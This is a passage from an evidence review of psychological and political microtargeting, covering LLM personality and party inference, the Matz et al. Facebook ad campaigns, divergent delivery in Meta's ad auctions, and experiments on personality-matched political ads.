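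Conversation can make personality easier to infer, depending on its purpose. In a 2024 experiment by Peters and colleagues, which *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) summarises, 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4 and completed a personality questionnaire. When the chatbot was set up to assess personality, its scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at about 0.45. It was least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People apparently reveal less about themselves when asking for help with a task than when answering questions meant to draw them out. However, a few minutes with an assistant is poor evidence of what could be inferred from the months of conversation that some users now have.

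*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports weaker results from a harder test, in which three language models read transcripts of interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between predicted and measured scores for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, from GPT-4.1 Mini, and some correlations were slightly negative. In a further test with a similar small model, predictions improved when the text increased from about 100 words or word fragments to 1,000, but not when the model received the full transcript. The model gave nearly the same scores each time the researchers repeated the request, so averaging several attempts would not remove its errors.

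The results are probably weak partly because the questionnaire had only two questions per trait. They also depend on the three models tested, which were small or cut-down systems even by 2025 standards. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results don't set a limit on what AI can infer from an interview.

Language models have shown a clearer advantage with political leanings. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats using posts on subjects other than politics. They scored it on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. GPT-4o reached 0.69 for users of Debate.org, a debating site, and 0.80 for Reddit users, and it generally beat older kinds of classifier. The researchers got the Reddit score by combining the model's most confident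 judgments about each person. When it judged one text at a time, it scored only 0.61. The model's confidence was informative, unlike in Piastra and Catellani's study.

The Reddit users were easier cases than ordinary voters, because the researchers had picked them from well-received commenters in two partisan communities. Party is also easier to detect than personality. Many Americans' tastes now align with their politics, so a mention of Tesla or Taylor Swift is a clue to party, whereas few topics separate introverts from extraverts as clearly. Better inference of politics shows that language models can pick up faint signals that older methods missed, but it does not guarantee that they can infer personality equally well.

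### What a correlation of 0.4 means for a campaign

A correlation of 0.4 is respectable in psychology, yet it leaves many people misclassified. Suppose that predicted and true extraversion both follow the familiar bell curve and are jointly normal, which roughly means that the relationship between them is a straight line with random scatter around it. The probability that a person's prediction falls on the same side of the average as their true score is then

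1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = 0.4 this gives 63%, against 50% for a coin toss.

The formula comes from geometry. After rescaling, each person is a point in a round cloud, and the predicted and true scores measure how far the point lies along two directions. The cosine of the angle between these directions is *r*, so they coincide when the correlation is 1 and are at right angles when it is 0. The prediction puts a person on the wrong side of the average when their point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. At *r* = 0.4 the angle is about 66 degrees, so the wedges cover 132 of the 360 degrees and contain 37% of the population.

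Most of these mistakes involve people near the middle. A person more extraverted than 60% of the population is classified on the correct side of the middle only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with about 81% for someone more extraverted than 98%.

How much sorting errors reduce the campaign's gain depends on how people respond to the messages. Suppose two advertisements do equally well on average, one suited to extraverts and one to introverts. Assume first that people's responses depend only on whether they are above or below average in extraversion. Compared with sending everyone the same advertisement, each correctly sorted person then produces some gain, and each wrongly sorted person an equal loss. If *a* is the share sorted correctly, the campaign keeps *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1, of the gain from a perfect measure. At a correlation of 0.4, that is 26%.

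The benefit of a matched message might instead grow in proportion to the trait, so that it is large for a strong extravert and close to zero for someone near the middle. Mistakes then reduce the gain less, because they mostly affect people for whom the choice of advertisement makes little difference. In this case the campaign keeps a fraction *r*, or 40%, of the gain it would get from perfect predictions.

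| Correlation | People on the correct side | Gain kept if only the side matters | Gain kept if the benefit grows with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 57% | 14% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 26% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 41% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 59% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Targeting helps less when one advertisement is stronger overall, as in the tram example, where perfect knowledge of everyone's personality added one percentage point. With 63% of residents sorted correctly, the campaign would gain less than a tenth of a point over sending everyone the lively advertisement. Sending the quiet one only to people whose predicted scores were clearly introverted would raise the gain to about 0.13 points. The 70% accuracy considered in that example would require a correlation of about 0.6, well above the average in any of the meta-analyses.

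A campaign that uses today's typical predictions could therefore improve its targeting considerably. Going from a correlation of 0.4 to a perfect measure would multiply the gain from targeting by 2.5 if the benefit grows with the trait, and by nearly four if the benefit depends only on whether a person is above or below average. More data or computing power could not raise the gain beyond what a perfect measure of that trait would give, and that maximum depends on how differently people respond to the messages.

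This ceiling applies to the trait, but online data also contain other information. Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's personality judgments predicted some life outcomes better than people's own questionnaire scores did, presumably because Likes also reflect habits, friends and circumstances that a personality test leaves out. If a persuader used such data to predict each person's response to a message directly, without estimating personality, the ceiling would instead depend on how much people's responses vary for any reason.

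## Do advertisements matched to personality sell more?

Advertisements matched to personality probably sell more than advertisements written for the opposite personality. In the best-known field test, people shown matched advertisements made 54% more purchases than people shown mismatched ones, or about one extra sale for every 19,000 people reached. It is uncertain how much of this difference came from the matching, because Facebook's software helped decide who saw which advertisement. Compared with sending everyone the single best advertisement, matching gained about 11% in one campaign and nothing in another.

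### The laboratory evidence

Psychologists had tested advertisements matched to personality before anyone tried them on Facebook. *Personalized Persuasion* (Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, 2012) tested five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one for each of the Big Five traits. The version for extraverts promised excitement, while the version for people high in neuroticism stressed safety. The 324 participants rated an advertisement more highly the better it matched their own personality.

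There is much more evidence on matching messages to motives, a broader category that includes goals and values. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais et al., 2022) combined 702 experimental tests and found that matched messages were modestly more persuasive on average. With that many tests, the basic idea that matching helps persuade people is fairly secure.

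It is less clear what a company would gain by guessing strangers' traits. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, pointed out that most earlier studies of matching messages to psychological traits were small, done in laboratories and reliant on questionnaires. Participants in such studies read an advertisement because a researcher asked them to, then gave an opinion without spending any money. Matz and colleagues therefore ran three advertising campaigns for real products, which together reached about 3.7 million people, and counted clicks, purchases and app installs.

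### Choosing an audience by a single Like

Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers used the Likes and test scores of myPersonality volunteers to calculate the average score of the people who liked each page, then picked the ten pages with the highest and lowest averages, ten of each. The extraverted list included "Making People Laugh" and the band Slightly Stoopid, and the introverted list included "Stargate" and "Computers". One Like from a list was enough to put a user in the audience, so the researchers didn't need to profile individual users.

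Audiences chosen in this way differ in more than personality. People who like "Stargate" may also differ from Slightly Stoopid's fans in age, income and taste. These other differences limit what the campaigns can show about personality itself, though a retailer has no reason to care which difference makes an advertisement work.

In the first two campaigns, the researchers wrote advertisements for each side of a trait and showed both kinds to both audiences, which gave four groups. They then looked for an interaction, meaning that the advantage of one kind of advertisement over the other differs between the audiences. A better-written advertisement should do better with both audiences, and an audience that is keener on the product should buy more whichever advertisement it sees, so neither difference would create an interaction.

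### Beauty products, crosswords and a puzzle game

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. It produced 390 purchases, divided as follows.

| Advertisement written for | Audience | People reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 159 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 114 |
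| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 144 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 81 |

The two matched groups made 238 purchases among 1.58 million people, or 151 per million. The two mismatched groups made 152 among 1.55 million, or 98 per million. The matched rate was 1.54 times the mismatched rate, an absolute difference of 53 purchases per million people reached, or about 0.005 percentage points. The interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

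A difference this small can still matter to a retailer. Based on the published costs, reaching a million people cost roughly £1,200 in all four groups, so the extra sales required no extra spending. The advertising cost per purchase was about £8 with matched advertisements and nearly £13 with mismatched ones.

Matching had no effect on clicks. In both the matched and mismatched groups, 0.33% of people clicked. Purchases differed, with 4.6 for every 100 clicks on matched advertisements and 3.0 for every 100 on mismatched ones. Perhaps matched advertisements attract more serious customers, but the same figures would appear if the matched advertisements had reached women who were already more likely to buy.

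The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. It ran for twelve days on Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's wider advertising network, and led to 500 installs among 84,176 people. This time matching raised the click rate, from 1.11% to 1.52%, as well as the install rate, from 0.51% to 0.66%.

The whole effect on installs came from the low-openness audience. In that group, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the matched advertisement, compared with 0.41% after seeing the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched advertisement (0.54% against 0.48%), but a gap that small could easily be chance.

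The third campaign had only one audience, the people to whom a games company already advertised its puzzle game. They liked similar games, and the database suggested that they were introverted on average. The researchers compared the company's usual text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a calmer one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Among people shown the calmer text, 0.37% installed the game, compared with 0.32% of those shown the usual one.

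This campaign had no extraverted audience, so it could not show whether the calmer text did better because it matched the audience's personality or because it was a better advertisement in general. Matz and colleagues cited further analysis as evidence that the text's general appeal was not the only explanation, but it may still have been part of the explanation.

### Objections from marketing researchers

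The journal that published the experiments printed two critical letters in 2018, along with replies from Matz and colleagues. In one letter, Byron Sharp, a professor of marketing science at the University of South Australia, and his colleagues Danenberg and Bellman objected that response rates were low and that differences between the advertisements complicated the comparison. According to the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, Sharp also found it awkward that the highest click rate came from an advertisement for extraverts shown to introverts.

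The reply defended the effects as robust, and the purchase figures considerably weaken the complaint about clicks. The combination with the highest click rate had the lowest purchase rate of the four, so clicks were a poor guide to sales. Low response rates limit the money at stake, but matching could still have raised those rates. The point about differences between advertisements applies fully to the puzzle game, but less to the first two campaigns, because both audiences saw both kinds of advertisement.

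Sharp's broader doubt is harder to answer. He said in a University of South Australia news release (2018) that there was "no real proof that psychographic targeting offers anything extra" and warned companies against spending heavily on it. He thought many businesses needed only geographical targeting. Evidence that matched advertisements work better than mismatched ones does not resolve his doubt, because a business that ignored personality would not deliberately send people mismatched ones.

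The other letter, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018), raised a more serious problem with the experiments. The experimenters had not randomly assigned users to advertisements. They chose an audience for each advertisement, and Facebook then chose which members of that audience would see it. If the women who saw matched advertisements were already more likely to buy cosmetics, they would have bought more even if the matching had no effect.

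Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was "highly unlikely" to explain their results. In the original article, they had adjusted the first campaign's results for age and the second's for age and gender, and the effects remained. The interaction between advertisement and audience also supports their reply. If Facebook had found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement would have done better with both audiences. To produce the interaction, the software would have had to find better customers for the introverted advertisement among introverts and for the extraverted one among extraverts.

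### How the platform chooses who sees an advertisement

When someone opens Facebook, advertisements compete in an automated auction for space on the page. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta chooses the winner by combining each advertiser's bid with a prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy, and an estimate of the advertisement's quality. Two advertisements for the same product can therefore be shown to different people, even when the advertiser requests the same audience and bids the same amount for both.

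In a comparison of advertisements, a platform may show each one to a different mix of users, which is called divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe these groups as "distinct, optimized, undetectable mixes". The apparent winner may only have reached people who were readier to respond, as the American Marketing Association explains in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), a summary of their research. Ali and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *Discrimination Through Optimization* that an advertisement's content and budget each affect who sees it on Facebook. Their real job and housing advertisements reached different mixes of men and women, and of racial groups, despite neutral targeting settings.

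When purchases are rare, even a slight difference between audiences can have a large effect. Suppose that only 5% of women would ever consider buying from the beauty retailer, and that every advertisement works equally well on them. If these women made up 6% of those who saw matched advertisements and 4% of those who saw mismatched ones, the matched advertisements would get 50% more purchases, which is close to the published result, even though matching had no benefit.

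Burtch and colleagues measured how often audiences differ in this way by examining 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two or more campaigns. They checked whether the people who saw each campaign were alike in basic characteristics, such as age and gender, and in 72 numbers that Meta's advertising system uses to summarise each user's behaviour. In 22% of the comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In the example of the beauty retailer, the gap between 6% and 4% is only about 0.09 standard deviations, so an imbalance well below the threshold could still mislead a researcher counting rare purchases.

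The 22% figure probably overstates the problem for researchers who change only an advertisement's wording, because many advertisers in the sample also varied their targeting, budgets or other settings. However, Meta's A/B tests randomly assign which of the two campaigns each user is eligible to see, a safeguard that Matz and colleagues' campaigns lacked.

Delivery seems to have been uneven in their crossword campaign. Within the low-openness audience, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. The published costs imply spending of about $240 on the first and $100 on the second. This doesn't prove that different kinds of people saw the two advertisements, and the researchers may have set the budgets themselves. But people were not equally likely to receive each version, whereas in a simple randomised experiment they would have been.

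In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) separated the effect of the platform's software from the effect of what people see. They ran three versions of an advertisement on Meta. The first was plain. The second looked the same to users, but the researchers gave the platform's software the information that went with the third version, which added visible text aimed at women. Any difference between the first two versions therefore came from the software, and any difference between the second and third came from the visible text.

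When the researchers bid high, the information given to the software raised women's share of the audience by 2.07 percentage points. The visible text lowered it by 0.68 points, perhaps because users' reactions fed back into delivery. An ordinary comparison of the plain and women's versions would have shown only the net rise of 1.39 points. The experiment shows that the software can respond to an advertisement's intended audience even when the advertisement looks no different to users. It measured who saw the advertisement, so it does not show how much divergent delivery distorts sales figures.

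### Can researchers correct for it?

Adjusting for age and gender, as Matz and colleagues did, is not enough. The software that picks who sees each advertisement uses far more information, so two 30-year-old women who saw different advertisements may differ in ways the researchers cannot observe. Pal and Susarla add that adjusting can introduce a new bias, because the advertisement affects which people see it. Even among 30-year-olds, the software picked the people who saw each advertisement for different reasons.

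Even with much better data, statistical adjustment alone does not reliably recover the results of randomised experiments. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Moakler (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?* on hundreds of Facebook experiments, using detailed user data and modern machine-learning methods. In an earlier comparison of 15 American experiments, the estimates were off by a factor of three in half the cases, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*.

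Those studies compared people who had seen an advertisement with people who had not. These groups probably differ more than the audiences of two similar advertisements do, so the errors in Matz and colleagues' campaigns are likely to be smaller. But the campaigns' headline ratio was only 1.54, so even a much smaller error could account for a good part of the apparent effect.

Meta's Lift tests avoid the problem by randomly splitting users into a group that can see the campaign and a control group that cannot. Meta runs the same auction for both. When the campaign wins an auction for someone in the control group, the system removes the campaign's advertisement and shows the next best one. The software's choices affect both groups alike, so the groups remain comparable. In 3,204 such tests, Burtch and colleagues found differences between the groups above 0.2 standard deviations in only 0.16%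 of comparisons.

A Lift test measures what a campaign adds compared with not running it. To test which of two advertisements works better on the same people, Burtch and colleagues recommend giving both campaigns the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding strategy and placement. Placement is easy to overlook, but it matters because Facebook and Instagram have different users. If Meta can choose between them, it may show one advertisement mostly on Facebook and the other mostly on Instagram. The crossword campaign was open to this problem because it ran on both platforms and on a wider network.

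With all these settings fixed, the imbalance disappeared, but the evidence for this is thin. Only three of the 181,890 tests met every condition. A search of two years of records found 17 more, and the researchers ran one of their own. Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time, though the fifth is Brett Gordon, one of the three critics in the 2018 letter. The researchers don't claim that these settings remove divergent delivery completely.

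Other researchers doubt that anyone outside the platforms can be sure. UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, reported that its researcher Dr Cornil considers the algorithms too complex for even their creators to know fully why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. That objection applies to explaining individual cases, whereas an experiment needs only groups that are alike on average. Such groups can still be hard to get through a platform. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026), a study that used Meta advertisements to show people videos, reported that the platform did not appear to have distributed the videos at random.

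### Matching against the single best advertisement

Some of the matching effect is probably real. If divergent delivery were unrelated to personality, it would have been as likely to favour the mismatched advertisements as the matched ones. The interaction between personality and advertisement went in the predicted direction in both campaigns that could test it, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. This is modest support, but it is consistent with the laboratory research, where participants' ratings did not depend on an advertising auction. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain. Facebook may also have amplified a real effect by learning which users responded to each advertisement and finding more people like them.

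Even if the published figures were free of bias, neither the 54% advantage in purchases nor the smaller one in installs would be the return to targeting. Both use mismatched advertisements as the baseline. The published counts allow a better comparison:

| Campaign and strategy | Response rate |
|---|---|
| Beauty retailer: matched advertisements | 151 purchases per million |
| Beauty retailer: introverted advertisement to everyone | 136 purchases per million |
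| Beauty retailer: mismatched advertisements | 98 purchases per million |
| Crossword app: matched advertisements | 0.72% installed |
| Crossword app: low-openness advertisement to everyone | 0.75% installed |
| Crossword app: mismatched advertisements | 0.48% installed |

The crossword figures give the two audiences equal weight, because the campaign reached them in such uneven numbers.

For the beauty retailer, personality targeting produced 15 more purchases per million people than showing everyone the introverted advertisement would have, an improvement of 11%. It would have cut the cost per purchase from about £8.90 to £8.10. The gain comes entirely from extraverts, since introverts see the same advertisement under either strategy. Extraverts made 144 purchases per million with the extraverted advertisement and 114 with the introverted one, but a gap at least that large would occur by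 chance about one time in ten. The campaign therefore gives strong evidence that matched advertisements sold more than mismatched ones, but only weak evidence that they sold more than the best single advertisement.

For the crossword app, the advertisement written for people low in openness did best with both audiences, so the company would have lost nothing by sending it to everyone, and might have gained slightly. The puzzle campaign had only one audience, so knowledge of personality helped the researchers write a better advertisement but not choose who should receive it. The company could have found the calmer text by testing several versions, without any personality data.

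These comparisons may understate the benefit of targeting for two reasons. Picking the best single advertisement after seeing the results can overstate its effect, because some of its lead may be luck. The campaigns also lacked a group that saw no advertisement, so the totals may include people who would have bought anyway. If there were 50 such customers per million, the matched advertisements would have added 101 purchases per million and the introverted advertisement 86. Targeting would still add 15 purchases per million, but that would be 17% more than the introverted advertisement added.

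To test whether matched advertisements sell more than the best single advertisement, the beauty retailer would need to show each strategy to about 10 million people, more than six times as many as saw the matched advertisements in the original campaign. An experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 purchases per million people. A company could run a Lift test of each strategy and compare how many sales each added, but this would take even more people because each test needs a control group.

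The value of an 11% gain depends on what the targeting costs. The beauty retailer appears to have paid nothing extra for it, but many advertisers do. *Overwhelming targeting options*, a study of audience segments on the music service Spotify, found that about half of them would need double the click rate of an untargeted campaign to justify their price. Narrow segments needed an especially large improvement, and poor data made it harder to achieve.

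Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they judged each person by a single Like, and a fuller profile would put fewer people in the wrong audience. But they also chose pages whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait, and acknowledged that they did not know whether matching works as well for people with less extreme scores. Most people score near the middle, so a retailer that extended the method to its whole market would mainly add people on whom matching may have much less effect.

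## Do political messages matched to personality change minds?

People rate political messages slightly higher when the messages suit their personality, but there is little evidence that matching changes how they vote. A beauty retailer can count purchases, but the political experiments did not record votes and relied on what people reported soon after seeing an advertisement. In some, participants rated how persuasive the advertisement seemed, and in others they answered questions about the candidate or party behind it.

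### Feelings towards a candidate and intention to vote

In *Inside the Voter's Mind*, Krotzek (2019) showed 199 American adults a Facebook-style ad for an invented independent candidate for Congress. The ad had five versions, one for each Big Five trait. The version for conscientious people stressed order and efficiency, while the version for people high in neuroticism focused on threats and uncertainty. Participants took a personality test, saw one randomly assigned version for up to 30 seconds, and then judged the candidate. Krotzek measured how well the ad matched each participant by their score, from 1 to 5, on the trait it addressed.

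Each extra point of matching went with a rise of 3.66 points in warmth towards the candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 15 points between the worst match and the best. Intention to vote for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.07 for each point of matching, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The warmth result may not be an effect of matching. People usually score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so those who saw the agreeable version of the advertisement tended to count as better matched than those who saw the neurotic version. If the agreeable version was simply more likeable, the results would look like a benefit from matching. Krotzek adjusted for gender, politics and similar characteristics, but not for which version people saw. When he analysed the five versions separately, none showed a significant effect, though each group had only about 40 people.

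The voting result doesn't rule out an effect either. In the same data, each extra point of warmth went with a rise of 0.06 in intention to vote, so a 3.66-point increase in warmth should have added about 0.22. The margin of error around the measured 0.07 runs from −0.27 to 0.40, which includes both 0.22 and zero.

In *Is Personality Key?*, Decker and Krämer (2023) used a design that separates the effect of matching an advertisement to personality from the effect of the advertisement's quality. They showed 368 people three advertisements on environmental policy from an invented German party. They randomly assigned participants to see either confident, forceful wording meant for extraverts or softer wording, made up of questions and suggestions, meant for introverts. They also randomized whether the advertisements agreed with views the participant had given earlier.

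Extraverts rated the forceful advertisements more highly and introverts the softer ones, but this accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. Matching advertisements to personality had no clear effect on opinions of the party or on intention to vote for it. Agreement with an advertisement's views affected ratings much more. On a five-point scale, people rated advertisements that supported their views 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than advertisements in the same style that opposed them.

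The softer wording raised intention to vote for the party by about half a point on a five-point scale among people whose views the party opposed, and made no clear difference among people it agreed with. On these results, the party should use the softer wording for everyone and would not need to know anyone's personality.

The best evidence that matching can affect voting intentions comes from *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (Zarouali, Dobber and colleagues, 2022). Its two experiments also came closer to what a campaign would do, because an algorithm estimated each participant's extraversion from text the participant had written. Participants later saw a political advertisement that either matched the estimate or clashed with it. The second experiment repeated the procedure with emotionally charged advertisements. Matched advertisements were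 more persuasive.

Decker and Krämer report that matching also improved participants' opinions of the party and increased their intention to vote for it, but the experiments covered only parties that already fitted the participant's broad political orientation. Matching might therefore help a left-wing party take votes from another left-wing party, which matters in a country with many parties, but the experiments don't show that it can move voters between left and right.

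A later experiment had less success when it used an algorithm to infer personality. In *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting*, Zarouali, Dobber and Schreuder (2024) showed 280 people either a rational or an emotional political advertisement. They used both a questionnaire and a machine-learning model to classify participants as thinking or feeling types, a distinction from the Myers-Briggs personality test. Matching the advertisement to the participant's type helped when they used the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect with the model's. A campaign would have to rely on something like the model, since few voters will fill in a personality test for it.

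Experiments of this size would usually miss a small effect on votes. Decker and Krämer could not distinguish the effect of matching on voting intention from zero. Their estimate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, and a study would need roughly 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. *Political Parties and Microtargeted Election Advertising*, by Pruysers and Blais, describes a larger test that randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to see one of the personality-tailored advertisements Cambridge Analytica had made for a midterm election. Their conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

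### Openness and real Facebook advertisements

A group based mainly at the University of Bristol has published a series of experiments on a single trait, openness. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) started with 1,552 political advertisements that Facebook users in the UK had seen between 2019 and 2021. They scored how strongly each advertisement should appeal to open people, using the group's earlier model for inferring personality from what people read. Participants then rated how persuasive ten of the advertisements were, from 1 to 5, and answered 12 questions about their own openness.

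The researchers measured mismatch as the gap between each person's openness score and the advertisement's, both in standard deviations. For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 points in the first study (440 participants) and by 0.08 in the second (about 800). Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Personality may not be the whole explanation, because the ten advertisements promoted different causes. People high in openness tend to be more left-wing, so they may have preferred some advertisements because they agreed with the cause.

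Two further studies, each with about 800 people, reduced this problem by using two versions of the same advertisement. OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote the originals to suit people high or low in openness. In one example, from the researchers' Scientific American article *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, the original called for everyone to have access to vaccines. The high-openness version invited readers to "Experience the extraordinary" and join a global movement. The low-openness version told them to protect their families and "Take the traditional approach". The rewriting changed the argument as well as the style, since the second version dropped universal access and appealed to self-protection.

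The effect was smaller with these rewritten advertisements. For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions and by 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-3's high- and low-openness versions barely differed in their openness scores, which gave participants less to respond to. ChatGPT also received an extra instruction to make its versions slightly more persuasive to the intended readers, so its better result may not be entirely due to a better model. For both models, the researchers tested only the ten pairs that differed most.

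No participants in these two studies saw the original advertisements, so the results only compare better-matched versions with worse-matched ones. They don't show whether either tailored version would have worked better than the original.

### Warning people about the tailoring

If tailored advertisements work by going unnoticed, a warning should weaken them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which reports three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each participant saw five advertisements that did not suit their personality and ten that did. A pop-up covered five of the matched ones until the participant closed it. In the later studies, the pop-up warned that the advertisement appeared "written in a style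 tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting.

Participants rated the mismatched advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points lower than the matched ones shown without a warning. The warning lowered ratings of matched advertisements by only 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third. All three drops were smaller than about 0.13 points, and the researchers had treated any change below that size as negligible in practice.

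By the same standard, the benefit of matching could be negligible. The estimates in all three studies exceed 0.13, but their margins of error extend down to 0.06 in the first study and 0.01 in the other two. The studies also excluded the middle 40% of people, for whom matching probably matters less.

The warning may have failed for reasons that would not apply in an election. Participants knew that their personality data came from surveys they had agreed to take, which is less alarming than learning that a party has been studying their Facebook activity. Carrella and colleagues also suggest that some people may have thought the pop-up confirmed that the advertisement suited them. A person can notice a warning, become more wary of the advertiser and still rate the advertisement as highly persuasive.

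### Rating an advertisement and being persuaded by it

Perceived persuasiveness is a person's judgment of how convincing a message is. Attitude change is the message's treatment effect on what people think. The experiments differ in which outcomes they measured:

| Experiment | Rating of the advertisement | View of the candidate or party | Intention to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krotzek | Not measured | Warmer | No clear effect |
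| Decker and Krämer | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Zarouali and colleagues (2022) | Higher | More favourable | Higher |
| Simchon and colleagues | Higher in three of four studies | Not measured | Not measured |
| Carrella and colleagues | Higher | Not measured | Not measured |

Simchon and colleagues defend their use of persuasiveness ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. But such a correlation can appear even when a message persuades nobody. Suppose residents read an advertisement for a tram and none of them change their minds. Those who already wanted a tram will still tend to call the advertisement convincing and to say afterwards that they support the tram, so the two answers will be correlated.

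Carrella and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and respond with evidence from experiments that followed people over time. In one, anti-vaping advertisements that participants found more persuasive at the start made them less susceptible to vaping much later. The Bristol group's questionnaire also includes items close to attitudes and intentions, such as whether the person likes the advertisement and would click on its link. These points make a reasonable case for treating ratings as a rough guide to persuasion, but they are weaker support for using ratings to estimate how many people changed their minds in an election, where many have settled loyalties and also hear from the other side.

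### How a rating becomes 2,490 people

Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses and counted anyone whose rating passed 3, the midpoint of the scale, as persuaded. They estimated that a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people than a typical mismatch.

Some simple assumptions come close to reproducing the figure. If openness scores for people and advertisements both follow a bell curve, the median gap between them is about 0.95 standard deviations. Closing that gap, at 0.08 points per standard deviation, raises the average rating by 0.076 points. Suppose that ratings also follow a bell curve, with an average of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.26, which are about the values in Carrella and colleagues' first study. The small rise then has the following effect at different cut-offs:

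| Rating that counts as persuaded | Share with a typical mismatch | Share with a perfect match | Extra people per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 40.6% | 42.9% | about 2,350 |
| Above 4 | 15.1% | 16.6% | about 1,450 |
| Above 4.5 | 7.7% | 8.6% | about 900 |

In this calculation, all 100,000 people rate the advertisement 0.076 points higher. The 2,350 counted as persuaded are those whose rating crossed the midpoint of 3, for example by rising from 2.95 to 3.03. An equal rise from 2.5 is not counted. The count is large because many ratings lie near the midpoint.

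The published figure of 2,490 also seems to depend on the advertisements that people wrote. The same calculation with the smaller effect from ChatGPT's versions gives about 900 extra people at a cut-off of 3. So 2,490 would be too high a forecast for AI-written advertisements, even of the change in ratings.

These figures don't measure votes, since the participants were not choosing between candidates and some of the advertisements were public health messages, which Facebook classes as political. With a typical mismatch, about 40,000 of the 100,000 people already count as persuaded, and nobody knows how many of them agreed with the advertisement before they saw it. The simulation also uses personality scores from questionnaires, so it leaves out the errors a campaign would make when guessing people's personalities.

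### Small effects and close elections

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Tom Stafford replotted the group's data to compare three sources of variation in the ratings. Ratings varied most between people, some of whom found advertisements in general much more persuasive than others did. They varied less between advertisements, but this variation was still far larger than the effect of matching advertisements to personality. He concluded that campaigns would do better to look for messages that persuade everyone than to fine-tune messages for different groups.

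Stafford's comparison relies on the same ratings as the original study, so it has the same weakness. An advertisement that people rate highly may not be the one that changes the most minds. Stafford describes research by the political scientist David Broockman in which campaign professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade people. A campaign would therefore have to run an experiment to find out which advertisement is more persuasive.

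Simchon and colleagues accept that their effects are small but argue that elections often turn on fractions of a percentage point, so a small effect across a large electorate can matter. Bernard (2024) agrees in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, noting that a few thousand votes in swing states can decide the American presidency, but he wonders whether the advantage would last once voters were used to tailored advertisements. Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues note in their slides, *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, that accepted medicines have small effects too. Antihistamines correlate at 0.11 with relief from sneezing and a runny nose, and ibuprofen at 0.14 with relief from pain.

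The matching effects are smaller than those, with correlations of about 0.05 for the original advertisements and 0.02 for ChatGPT's versions, judging by the published test statistics. The drug trials also measured relief, whereas the Bristol studies measured opinions of the advertisement.

Small effects could still matter in close elections. If only one in ten of the 2,490 became a vote, a campaign would gain 249 votes per 100,000 people, enough to decide a very tight race. But nobody has measured that conversion rate, and it could be zero. Scale would also multiply the benefit of any other improvement, so a campaign that cares about a gain of 0.076 points should care more about the larger differences between advertisements, which it can exploit without knowing its voters' personalities.

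## How much could targeting add in principle?

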